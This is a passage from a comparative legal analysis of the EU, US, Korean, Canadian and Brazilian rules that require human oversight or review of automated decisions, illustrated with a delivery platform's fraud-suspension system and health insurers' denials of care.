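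The official guidance that might fill the gap is still missing. The European Commission has said it will issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. The Act already required guidelines on Article 14, and the July amendments added a requirement for guidelines on Article 26 but set no deadline for them. Technical standards are late too. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as something for regulators to finalise. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. It may help providers in the meantime, but it can't settle what the article means for the whole EU.

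### Adding a reviewer does not change the class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, putting a person in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk class, though a company used to the GDPR might hope it would.

For systems that aren't part of a regulated product, the risk class depends on whether the provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect this part of the classification. Providers can't make a system low-risk just by requiring somebody to approve its output.

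There is a way out, which the Commission calls the filter. A provider may exempt a listed system if it is meant only to

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them; or
- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

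The provider assesses this itself and must document its assessment. The type and degree of human involvement can count as evidence, for instance by helping to show that an official had finished a decision before the system checked it for consistency.

In that situation the system must not replace or influence the official's decision without "proper human review". The Commission explains that a proper review is meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer considers the system's result together with the elements that went into the original decision, and the system gives information about each discrepancy instead of merely flagging it. This describes a good review more concretely than anything in Article 14, but it is a condition for exempting a system and doesn't formally apply to people who oversee high-risk systems.

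The filter is narrow. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare for an assessment, because its output plays a decisive role. Providers can't use the filter by splitting a system into parts if the parts' joint output materially influences the decision. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task would otherwise qualify. Most systems that score people for jobs, loans or benefits profile them, so few of their providers will be able to use the filter.

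### Whether the delivery platform's system is high-risk

The annex includes AI meant for deciding whether to end a working relationship, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. According to the Commission's draft, permanently suspending someone's platform account deprives them of access to their work, whatever their contract says, and long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects. In one example, the draft classifies as high-risk a tutoring platform's software that suspends self-employed teachers for a month after three weeks of low scores, then deactivates their accounts if the scores stay low.

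The Commission leaves out systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for medical and safety reasons or to protect property and company assets. The delivery platform could also argue that its fraud system falls under this exclusion because the system exists to stop people stealing from the company.

That argument has some force for a system that detects fake orders and blocks the payments. It is less convincing when the system suspends a worker, because it then also affects whether that person can work. The draft doesn't deal with this overlap directly. A brief suspension while a reviewer checks the account is harder to classify than a permanent one, and a platform with many brief suspensions might still be covered by the Commission's reference to "frequent" suspensions.

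If the annex does cover the system, having human reviewers does not stop it from being high-risk. Another of the Commission's examples is a ride-hailing company that sets drivers' pay by algorithm. Human oversight exists formally, but in practice the algorithm determines pay and appeals rarely change the result. The system is high-risk because it decides pay, and the weak oversight would be a separate problem under Articles 14 and 26.

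The guidelines were still a draft in November, according to Legal 500. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### The new dates and the older systems

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again.

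Many systems will remain outside the rules after those dates. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the Act's rules for operators generally apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a software company that lawfully sells one copy of a fraud system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but there is no equivalent for private deployers.

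The delivery platform could therefore run its present system for years without having to provide human oversight under Articles 14 and 26. How long will depend on which updates count as a significant change in design, since fraud systems need frequent updates as fraudsters change their methods. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, regardless of the system's age.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

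South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, and that operates in one of the areas the Act lists. These include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, public services, and assessments with a major effect on a person's rights and duties. The Act gives hiring and loan screening as examples of such assessments. A courier's suspension isn't among the examples, but it could arguably be the same sort of assessment.

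Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and keep documents. It also requires "human management and supervision" of the AI. The Act gives little detail about what this involves. It has no equivalent of the EU's list of abilities, sets no staffing level, and leaves the detail to a presidential decree and guidance from the science ministry.

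The duty also falls on different organisations than in the EU. The Act binds "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI or offer products or services using it. It treats those who receive the product or service as users. An employer that buys a screening tool for its own hiring looks more like a user, in which case the supplier is responsible for supervision. In the EU, the same employer would be a deployer and have to appoint competent overseers under Article 26. The delivery platform's position in Korea may depend on whether its fraud system is part of the service it offers or a tool it bought to manage its workers.

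Operators must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. Even after that, the ministry could fine a company over poor supervision only if the company disobeyed an order to correct or stop the conduct.

### Memorandum M-25-21 in the United States

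In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, imposes a general oversight duty on federal agencies but excludes national security systems. It would cover a federal benefits agency with a fraud system like the delivery platform's, but it doesn't cover the platform itself because it doesn't bind private companies.

Under the memorandum's "principal basis" test, a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, as in the EU's high-risk rules. But the test also depends on how much weight the output carries, so agencies have some room to argue that a score was only one factor among several. The memorandum limits this by listing uses that it presumes to be high-impact. An agency that disagrees about a listed use has to document its reasons.

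For each high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. It must also train the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and manage its risks, and provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, the AI should have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Like the EU and South Korean rules, these requirements set no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

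Unlike Articles 14 and 26, the memorandum has a general waiver. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency could easily invoke the second ground in a surge. If a recession doubled benefit claims, it might argue that proper oversight of its fraud system would delay payments to people who urgently need them.

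Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't comply and has no waiver or other exemption, the agency must stop using the AI. If a benefits agency had to stop during a surge, its staff would have to take over the system's work and would have even less time for each case.

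## Decisions that the law reserves to a person

An organisation can meet its oversight duties while letting a high-impact system decide cases, as long as people can step in. But some laws reserve particular decisions to a person, and in medicine that person must hold a licence. For these decisions, the system may only flag, score or recommend.

Such a rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the organisation usually can't avoid it by getting the affected person's consent or by showing that its contract with them requires automation. But the rule only works if there is some way to tell whether the reviewer made the decision or just signed off on the system's output.

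A doctor at a health insurer might sign 300 denials an hour, or one every 12 seconds, all prepared by software. Patients have accused the US insurer Cigna of a similar practice. Even if the doctor is qualified and has full authority to refuse to sign, whether each signature counts as a decision depends on what the law requires the doctor to do before signing.

### Suspending a platform worker

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, adopted in October 2024, covers work organised through apps, such as delivery and ride-hailing. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment", "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

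The recitals define "restrict" to cover any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. A platform therefore can't have software stop sending orders to a courier whose account remains open.

Article 10(5) makes no exception for suspected fraud or for short suspensions. On the delivery platform, the fraud system could flag 12,000 accounts in a day but could not suspend any of them. Each account would stay open until a person decided, so the platform would bear any harm from delays. Platforms have good reasons to act fast. The directive's recitals mention people who rent their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors, and call for reliable identity checks.

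It is less clear whether a person must make the decision to withhold pay. Article 11 requires written reasons for refusing payment as well as for suspension, but Article 10(5) doesn't mention refusing payment. A platform might let its software hold back a suspicious payment while a reviewer considers the account. A worker who lost a week's pay that way could argue that the detriment was equivalent to that of a suspension.

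The directive doesn't list what the person must examine before suspending a worker, but it requires the platform to give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and to name a contact person who can discuss the facts behind it. If the reviewer only clicked "confirm", the platform could give only the system's reasons.

It is also unclear whether one manager could approve a list of 3,000 suspensions at once. Article 10(5)'s reference to the account of "a person" and the duty to give reasons to each worker both suggest individual decisions, but the text doesn't expressly forbid batch approval.

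The directive is more explicit about staffing than the EU's AI Act. Article 10(2) requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate the impact of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding it, a protection the Polish job advisers apparently lacked.

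Article 10(2) sets no ratio of staff to cases and no minimum time. Its staffing duty still seems to apply when a platform has too few people to decide on suspensions. A suspension that starts with a fraud flag is a decision the system "supports", and the overseers must be able to override individual decisions, which takes time for each one. A platform could argue, less convincingly, that the staffing duty covers only overseeing decisions and Article 10(5) covers only taking them, so that such a shortage breaches neither.

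To prove compliance, a platform would need records of who decided each case and what they looked at. National courts and authorities must be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, and courts can order it to disclose even confidential material. An obvious request would be for the time between a reviewer opening a file and suspending the account. Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum.

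The ban would also survive the proposed rewrite of Article 22, since it is in a separate law.

### Four countries by the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), based on an EUobserver survey, adds Lithuania, which makes four out of 27. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had enacted parts of the directive.

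A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does. In Germany, therefore, the delivery platform would still be bound mainly by Article 22, with its exceptions. The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in adopting such laws, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay with another directive. It also suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked.

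The wording of national laws could matter as much as the date. Estonia chose to implement only the minimum. In July, a ministry adviser told Delovye Vedomosti (*Платформы довольны*, 2026) that under the draft law a person would have to take part in decisions to dismiss workers, block their accounts or limit their payments. If nobody took part, the worker could demand a review. "Take part in" is weaker than "taken by", although the adviser may have been paraphrasing. On payments, the draft as he described it was clearer than the directive.

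A right to demand a review would also be a mild consequence on its own, because the platform could suspend an account first and involve a person only after a complaint. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, promised something firmer in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026), saying platforms would bear the burden of proof when they blocked an account. The burden of proof also decided the Amsterdam case against Uber.

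### Corroboration in California

California's Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, deals with employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a similar bill, and it applies from 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text.

An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

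The Act's requirements depend on the words "solely" and "primarily", but it defines neither. An employer that gave a score 40% of the weight in a dismissal might have no duty to corroborate it, and that weight may not be measurable in practice.

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system) or with other relevant information. The Act's examples of other information are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. Because the Act joins these two sources with "or", the reviewer can rely on the system's own data alone.

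Suppose a broken location feed makes a courier appear to have stood still for an hour while claiming to deliver food. A reviewer who checks only that feed will corroborate the fraud flag. The restaurant's order record or a phone call to the courier would reveal the mistake, but the Act doesn't require the reviewer to use either. Checking the system's own data would still catch some errors, such as a score that doesn't match the data behind it, but it is least useful when bad data has produced thousands of false flags.

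An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required a person to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawyers' advice to employers still resembles that version. CDF Labor Law (2026) says a manager will need to review evaluations, files and interviews, and The National Law Review advises employers to confirm that reviewers can "independently verify" each tool's output. Both practices would be sensible, but the signed text requires less.

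The legislature also narrowed who is protected. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that it changed "worker" to "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the list of decisions. It also removed workers' right to sue for damages themselves, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The delivery platform's couriers could point to the Act's broad definition of "employ" as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", but if they are independent contractors, those edits make it hard to argue that the legislature meant to include them. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which set three conditions for human involvement, apply separately.

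SB 947 sets no minimum review time or staffing level. Its strength is in its rules on proof. An employer that relied primarily on a system for a decision must say so in writing when it tells the employee about the decision, and must also state in writing that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. In a legal proceeding over the ban on sole reliance or the duty to corroborate, once the other side shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without records of its reviews would struggle to show either.

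The penalty is $500 per violation. If the delivery platform's couriers were employees and the platform disciplined 12,000 of them in a day without corroboration, the penalties could total $6 million.

### Denying care as not medically necessary

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for treatment that they judge not "medically necessary". California had rules on who makes that judgement before it passed Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. According to a California Assembly analysis, a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, could approve, modify, delay or deny requests for treatment. Since 1 January 2025, the Act has kept the judgement with clinicians when insurers use AI.

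Under California's SB 1120, a licensed physician or other qualified professional must review and decide whether care is medically necessary, and the insurer must clearly document how it reached the decision (Brown and Grimm, 2025, in *Healthcare AI 2025*). Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* adds that the clinician must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. SB 1120 is therefore more specific than SB 947 or the Platform Work Directive about what the reviewer must read. Like SB 947, it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case.

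A separate federal rule covers Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health coverage, mostly to older people. Under the rule as published in FindLaw's *Organization determinations* in January 2025, an insurer that expects to deny all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity must have a physician or other appropriate health professional review it before issuing the decision. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence and "sufficient medical and other expertise", including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

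The federal rule applies only to adverse decisions, so it doesn't stop an insurer from approving requests automatically. This is a sensible use of scarce clinicians, because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. But the quoted rule requires the clinician to "review" the denial and leaves the insurer to issue it, without specifying what happens if the clinician disagrees. Under SB 1120, as Brown and Grimm describe it, the clinician makes the decision.

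That paragraph of the federal rule also does not list the records the clinician must read. An insurer's own policy may be more specific. Centene, for example, tells its Medicare plans to decide case by case, using information that includes the medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. An auditor could compare the insurer's access logs with that policy.

The federal government has shown little interest in adding to its rule. In April 2025 the agency that runs Medicare did not adopt a proposal to prohibit plans from discriminating when they use AI to decide on prior authorisation, according to Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. Crowell's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) says that a further rule, published in April 2026, pursued "a broad deregulatory agenda". The changes that Crowell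 highlights concern marketing, enrolment, documentation and reporting, which suggests that clinician review of denials remains in place. Lighter documentation duties could still make it harder to check how a clinician reviewed a case, depending on which records they affect.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision when an automated system scores at the higher impact levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into production, and the score assigns the system to one of four levels.

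The assessment covers several kinds of effects, including those on people's rights, health and economic interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level also depends on how long the decision's effects last and whether the department can reverse them. A benefits office with a fraud system like the delivery platform's might rate a three-day payment freeze as brief and reversible, though someone who missed the rent because of it might disagree. The office's rating could place the system at a level where software can decide alone.

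The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't skip the assessment by promising that an official will make the final decision.

The department has to review the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. A sudden rise in cases arguably changes neither, so it probably wouldn't move a system to a higher level or bring in more people.

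Departments must also publish the results of the assessment, so outsiders can see how serious the department thinks the system's effects are and therefore whether a person has to make the final decision. Outsiders would need the department's case records to learn whether an official considered a particular file. The requirement that a person make the final decision does not set how long the official must spend on a file or how many officials a department needs.

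### Three hundred denials an hour

SB 1120 is clearest on the doctor who signs every 12 seconds. If a clinician has to review the patient's medical history and records, signing without that review breaches the law, however well qualified the doctor is. The pace alone would be strong evidence that no review took place, because nobody can read a medical history in 12 seconds.

The insurer would probably reply that the doctor read a summary prepared by the software. That might be enough for some simple requests. But if the summary omitted an earlier treatment that had failed, the doctor couldn't notice, and it is hard to call that a review of the records. The insurer might also argue that the doctor had approved the software's criteria in advance and each denial merely applied them. This fails too, because the criteria can't include what is in one patient's file.

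The Medicare Advantage rule also requires more than a signature, since the clinician must "review" the decision, but how much more is open to argument. A doctor could meet the requirements on licence and expertise without ever opening the file, so a regulator would have to argue that 12 seconds is too short to count as a review. That seems right for most clinical questions but is less certain for a request that plainly fails a coverage criterion.

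Under SB 947, the signer would be a manager approving dismissals. The Act forbids the manager to sign without looking, because that corroborates nothing. But a manager who sees the score next to the data that produced it might take 12 seconds to check that they match, and the employer could claim that this was corroboration. A court would have little basis in the text for requiring more, particularly since the legislature dropped the word "independent".

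A person pressing the button might satisfy the literal wording of Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, but European courts may well require more. The Amsterdam judges refused to count a symbolic act as human involvement under the GDPR, and it would be odd if a stricter law accepted one. The platform's duties to employ sufficient staff and give reasons also support requiring more than a symbolic act, but a platform can argue otherwise until a court rules on Article 10(5).

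Canada's rule comes closest to requiring only an official's signature, because it concerns who makes the final decision. An official who approved 300 benefit refusals an hour could claim to have made every one of those decisions. A refused applicant might have a stronger case under general administrative law, which expects officials to use their own discretion instead of automatically following a recommendation.

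None of the five laws sets a maximum number of decisions per hour. Such a limit would be the simplest rule to check, but it would be crude, since a sensible limit for cancer treatment would be far too low for routine blood tests. Without a limit, somebody has to obtain the time records and persuade a court or regulator that it was impossible to review files properly at that pace. That should be easy at 300 decisions an hour, but at 20 an hour, or three minutes a file, an insurer could put up a serious defence.

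## The right to have a person review a decision afterwards

Many organisations let a system decide first and have a person review the case only if somebody objects. The decision has usually taken effect by then, but the person objecting can tell the reviewer what is wrong with it, which is help that a doctor signing denials before they go out doesn't get.

The best-known version of this right is in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which lets people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest a decision. It covers solely automated decisions that an organisation bases on a contract or on consent. Article 22C of the UK GDPR has similar safeguards. In the United States, Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 provides for "meaningful human review" of certain adverse decisions from 1 January 2027. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers complaints about content moderation, and Brazil, Quebec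 and China have related provisions in their privacy laws.

| Law | Who may ask | Deadline for the answer | Who reviews | What the reviewer must consider | Is the decision paused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | People subject to a solely automated significant decision based on contract or consent | One month, extendable by two | A person acting for the organisation | Not specified, but the person may give a point of view | No provision |
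| UK GDPR, Article 22C | People subject to a solely automated significant decision | None in the article | A person acting for the organisation | Not specified, but the person may make representations | No provision |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | People with an adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | 45 days in the draft rules | A trained person with authority to override | Relevant, available primary evidence | "Where possible" in the August draft |
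| DSA, Article 20 | Users whose content or account a platform restricted, and people whose reports it rejected | "Timely" | Qualified staff must supervise | The grounds in the complaint | No provision |
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | People whose interests a solely automated decision affects | None in the article | A person or software | Not specified | No provision |
| Quebec, section 12.1 of the private-sector privacy act | People subject to an exclusively automated decision | None in the section | A staff member able to review the decision | The person's observations | No provision |
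| China, PIPL Article 24 | People whose rights an automated decision greatly affects | None in the article | Not specified | Not specified | No provision |

Colorado adopted its final rules in November 2026, and they may differ in detail from the drafts of August and October.

### Who may ask

The EU, UK, Brazilian and Quebec provisions apply only to solely automated decisions. If a reviewer was meaningfully involved before the decision was made, these provisions give the person concerned no right to have it reviewed afterwards, even if the reviewer made a mistake.

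People often can't tell whether a decision about them was solely automated. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Article 22C to the UK GDPR, which requires organisations to give people information about solely automated decisions. But an employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions, as many in the ICO's recruitment study did, sees no reason to send that information, so rejected candidates don't learn that they can ask for a review.

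Colorado's right also covers decisions in which a person took part. Under the 6 May Senate text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a tool "materially influences" a decision if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft rules presumed such influence when a decision-maker had seen an individual score or recommendation and the decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even if the manager interviews all of them and reads their files. An employer can rebut it, for instance by showing that the manager independently analysed substantial primary evidence.

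The adopted rules keep much of this approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a manager who mostly interviews the applicants an AI ranked highest. The ranking may have materially influenced the outcome, so the rejected applicants could ask for a human review even though a human had rejected them.

The Colorado law covers companies of any size and nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). However, the state's Department of Law says it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq.

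The delivery platform's couriers would probably have no right to a review in Colorado. The Senate text covers work only if it creates or may create "an employer-employee relationship", which leaves out most independent contractors. It also excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. A courier who is an employee could argue that this exclusion covers detecting fraud but not deciding whether someone keeps a job, though the wording doesn't settle the question.

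In California, Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must, with some exceptions, either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. A business that expects many people to opt out may find it cheaper to offer the appeal.

China's Article 24 gives people a right to an explanation and a right to refuse decisions made only by automated means, if those decisions have a major influence on their rights and interests. Someone who refuses presumably gets a decision involving a person, but the article doesn't specify who that person must be or what they must look at.

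### How long the person waits

The GDPR's general rule gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, and up to two more months where necessary, given the complexity and number of requests. Article 22C of the UK GDPR sets no deadline, but Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about how and when organisations must provide its safeguards. Platform workers in the EU should eventually get faster answers, because Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives platforms two weeks to answer a request for review.

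In Colorado, a deployer has 30 days to tell someone about an adverse outcome. The October draft allowed ten days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 days from receipt of the request to complete the review. An applicant who heard of a rejection on day 30 and asked for a review the same day might not get an answer until day 75, by which time the employer would probably have filled the job.

Long deadlines do less harm if the decision is on hold. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules that would have required deployers to pause an adverse outcome "where possible" during a human review and while correcting wrong data. National Law Review reports that the October draft included the pause for data correction.

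None of the other six laws has a similar pause in its provision on review. A pause would protect a courier wrongly suspended for fraud, but if every request for review restored an account, people committing fraud would request reviews too. The platform could limit the damage by restoring the account and withholding only the disputed payments. The phrase "where possible" lets a deployer argue that no such arrangement would work.

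A wrongful three-day suspension ends before any of these deadlines. The courier can still use a review to clear their record, but will recover the lost earnings only if the platform or a court awards compensation.

### Who looks again, and at what

Article 22(3) requires "human intervention" but does not describe it. Under the joint guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, someone reviewing a decision afterwards should meet much the same standards as a reviewer involved before it, and should also consider anything the person affected has submitted.

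In the UK, police forces that reconsider a decision after withholding the usual safeguards must do so with "meaningful human involvement", but Article 22C, which covers organisations such as banks, requires only "human intervention". Parliament seems unlikely to have meant a bank's review to be weaker than a police force's, and a court might well read the same standard into both provisions.

Colorado's definition is fuller. In the Senate text, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision and must

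- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations, the types of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The third condition directly targets automation bias, so it is more demanding than the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. Compliance with it is also hard to prove, because a low reversal rate is as ambiguous here as it is for reviews before a decision.

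The August draft added that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. It barred managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating, and it barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. The October draft was more flexible, according to Mondaq. It allowed outside reviewers if the deployer stayed accountable and did not influence individual outcomes, and it let reviewers use simpler tools to summarise, organise or translate information. Those changes would help a deployer add reviewers quickly, but a summary can leave out an important fact, as it could for the insurer's doctor.

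A reviewer doesn't always have to reread the whole file. The August draft distinguished errors in how a tool worked from cases in which the tool lacked important information. In its example of missing information, a landlord's system counts lease violations against a tenant even though an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the system again would repeat the mistake, so a reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

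In another, much less demanding example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The draft said no further review was necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence, unless a credit score counts as such evidence. The review also doesn't help a customer who thinks the threshold is unfair.

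The draft also said that fully reversing a decision indicates that the review was meaningful. At the public hearing on 26 October, participants asked whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the outcome changed, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Quality is the better test, because a reviewer can carelessly reverse a correct decision, and upholding a decision can take as much work as overturning it.

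Under Article 20 of the DSA, platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A platform could therefore let software draft a reply or recommend an outcome, as long as staff take a real part in the decision. Colorado's August draft would have prohibited a decision-making system from helping in this way.

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, originally promised review of automated decisions "by a natural person", but a provisional measure removed those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a human reviewer in 2019, in a version that would have let the regulator take account of an organisation's size and the volume of its data processing, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. As now worded, Article 20 seems to let an organisation review an automated decision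 with another automated process. This can work well if the input was wrong and someone has corrected it, but if the model is at fault, running it again is likely to produce the same answer.

Quebec's rule lets people submit observations to a staff member "in a position to review the decision". It doesn't expressly require the staff member to reconsider the decision, though submitting observations would serve little purpose if nobody considered them.

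### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado's statute grants human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors for deciding what is reasonable: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the value of looking at the primary evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost and feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. No single factor was decisive, and the deployer had to prove its case with specific evidence.

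Under the draft, a review was presumed reasonable if the decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules also specify when companies can decline a request.

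Two of these factors favour deployers in a surge, so the right is weakest when many people need it at once. An employer with four reviewers and 5,000 requests can argue that it lacks capacity much more convincingly than it could the week before, even if it caused the surge by installing a faulty update. The burden of proof should stop it from relying on the size of the queue alone. A regulator could ask why it had only four reviewers, or why it didn't hire outside ones.

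Enforcement is uncertain for now. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in federal court. On 27 April 2026 the court barred the state's attorney general from investigating or suing over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request for an injunction, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (November 2026). The order does not invalidate the law.

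xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) dates the adoption to about 20 November, which puts the deadline in mid-December, and notes that xAI may not file at all. The rules themselves take effect only after a formal opinion from the attorney general, filing with the Secretary of State and a further 20 days after publication.

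The order appears to permanently shield violations committed in early 2027 from enforcement, and the Senate text gives individuals no new right to sue. If an employer ignored a request for review that January, the attorney general might never be able to pursue the violation under this law.

Even without the order, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated. The Senate text gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is not much for checking whether companies across the state review decisions properly.

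The department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general later. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. As a fallback, it proposed phasing in the duties, starting with the most important ones, including human review.

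### Why it takes fewer reviewers

Suppose the delivery platform reviews all 1,000 accounts flagged on a normal day before it suspends any of them. At 12 minutes each, the reviews take 200 hours, which requires 34 reviewers working six hours each. If the platform instead suspends the accounts automatically and one worker in ten asks for a review, the reviews take 20 hours, which four reviewers can cover.

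Some of that saving is sensible, because people who know the system was right have less reason to object, so reviewers spend more of their time on doubtful cases. People who object may also bring evidence the platform didn't have, such as a photograph of a delivery or a message from the restaurant.

The rest of the saving comes from workers who were wronged but didn't ask for a review. The platform can't tell from its queue how many of the 900 workers who didn't ask were wronged.

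### People who never ask

Private Medicare plans in the United States fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Only 11.7% of those denials were appealed, but insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the ones that were. The figures include denials by people as well as by software.

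The appeal rate is even lower in plans sold through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. KFF found that enrollees in these plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

Four-fifths is probably too high an estimate of the share of all Medicare Advantage denials that were mistaken, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time. But about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. If only one in ten of those would have been overturned on appeal, that would be another 280,000, nearly as many as the roughly 305,000 that insurers did overturn.

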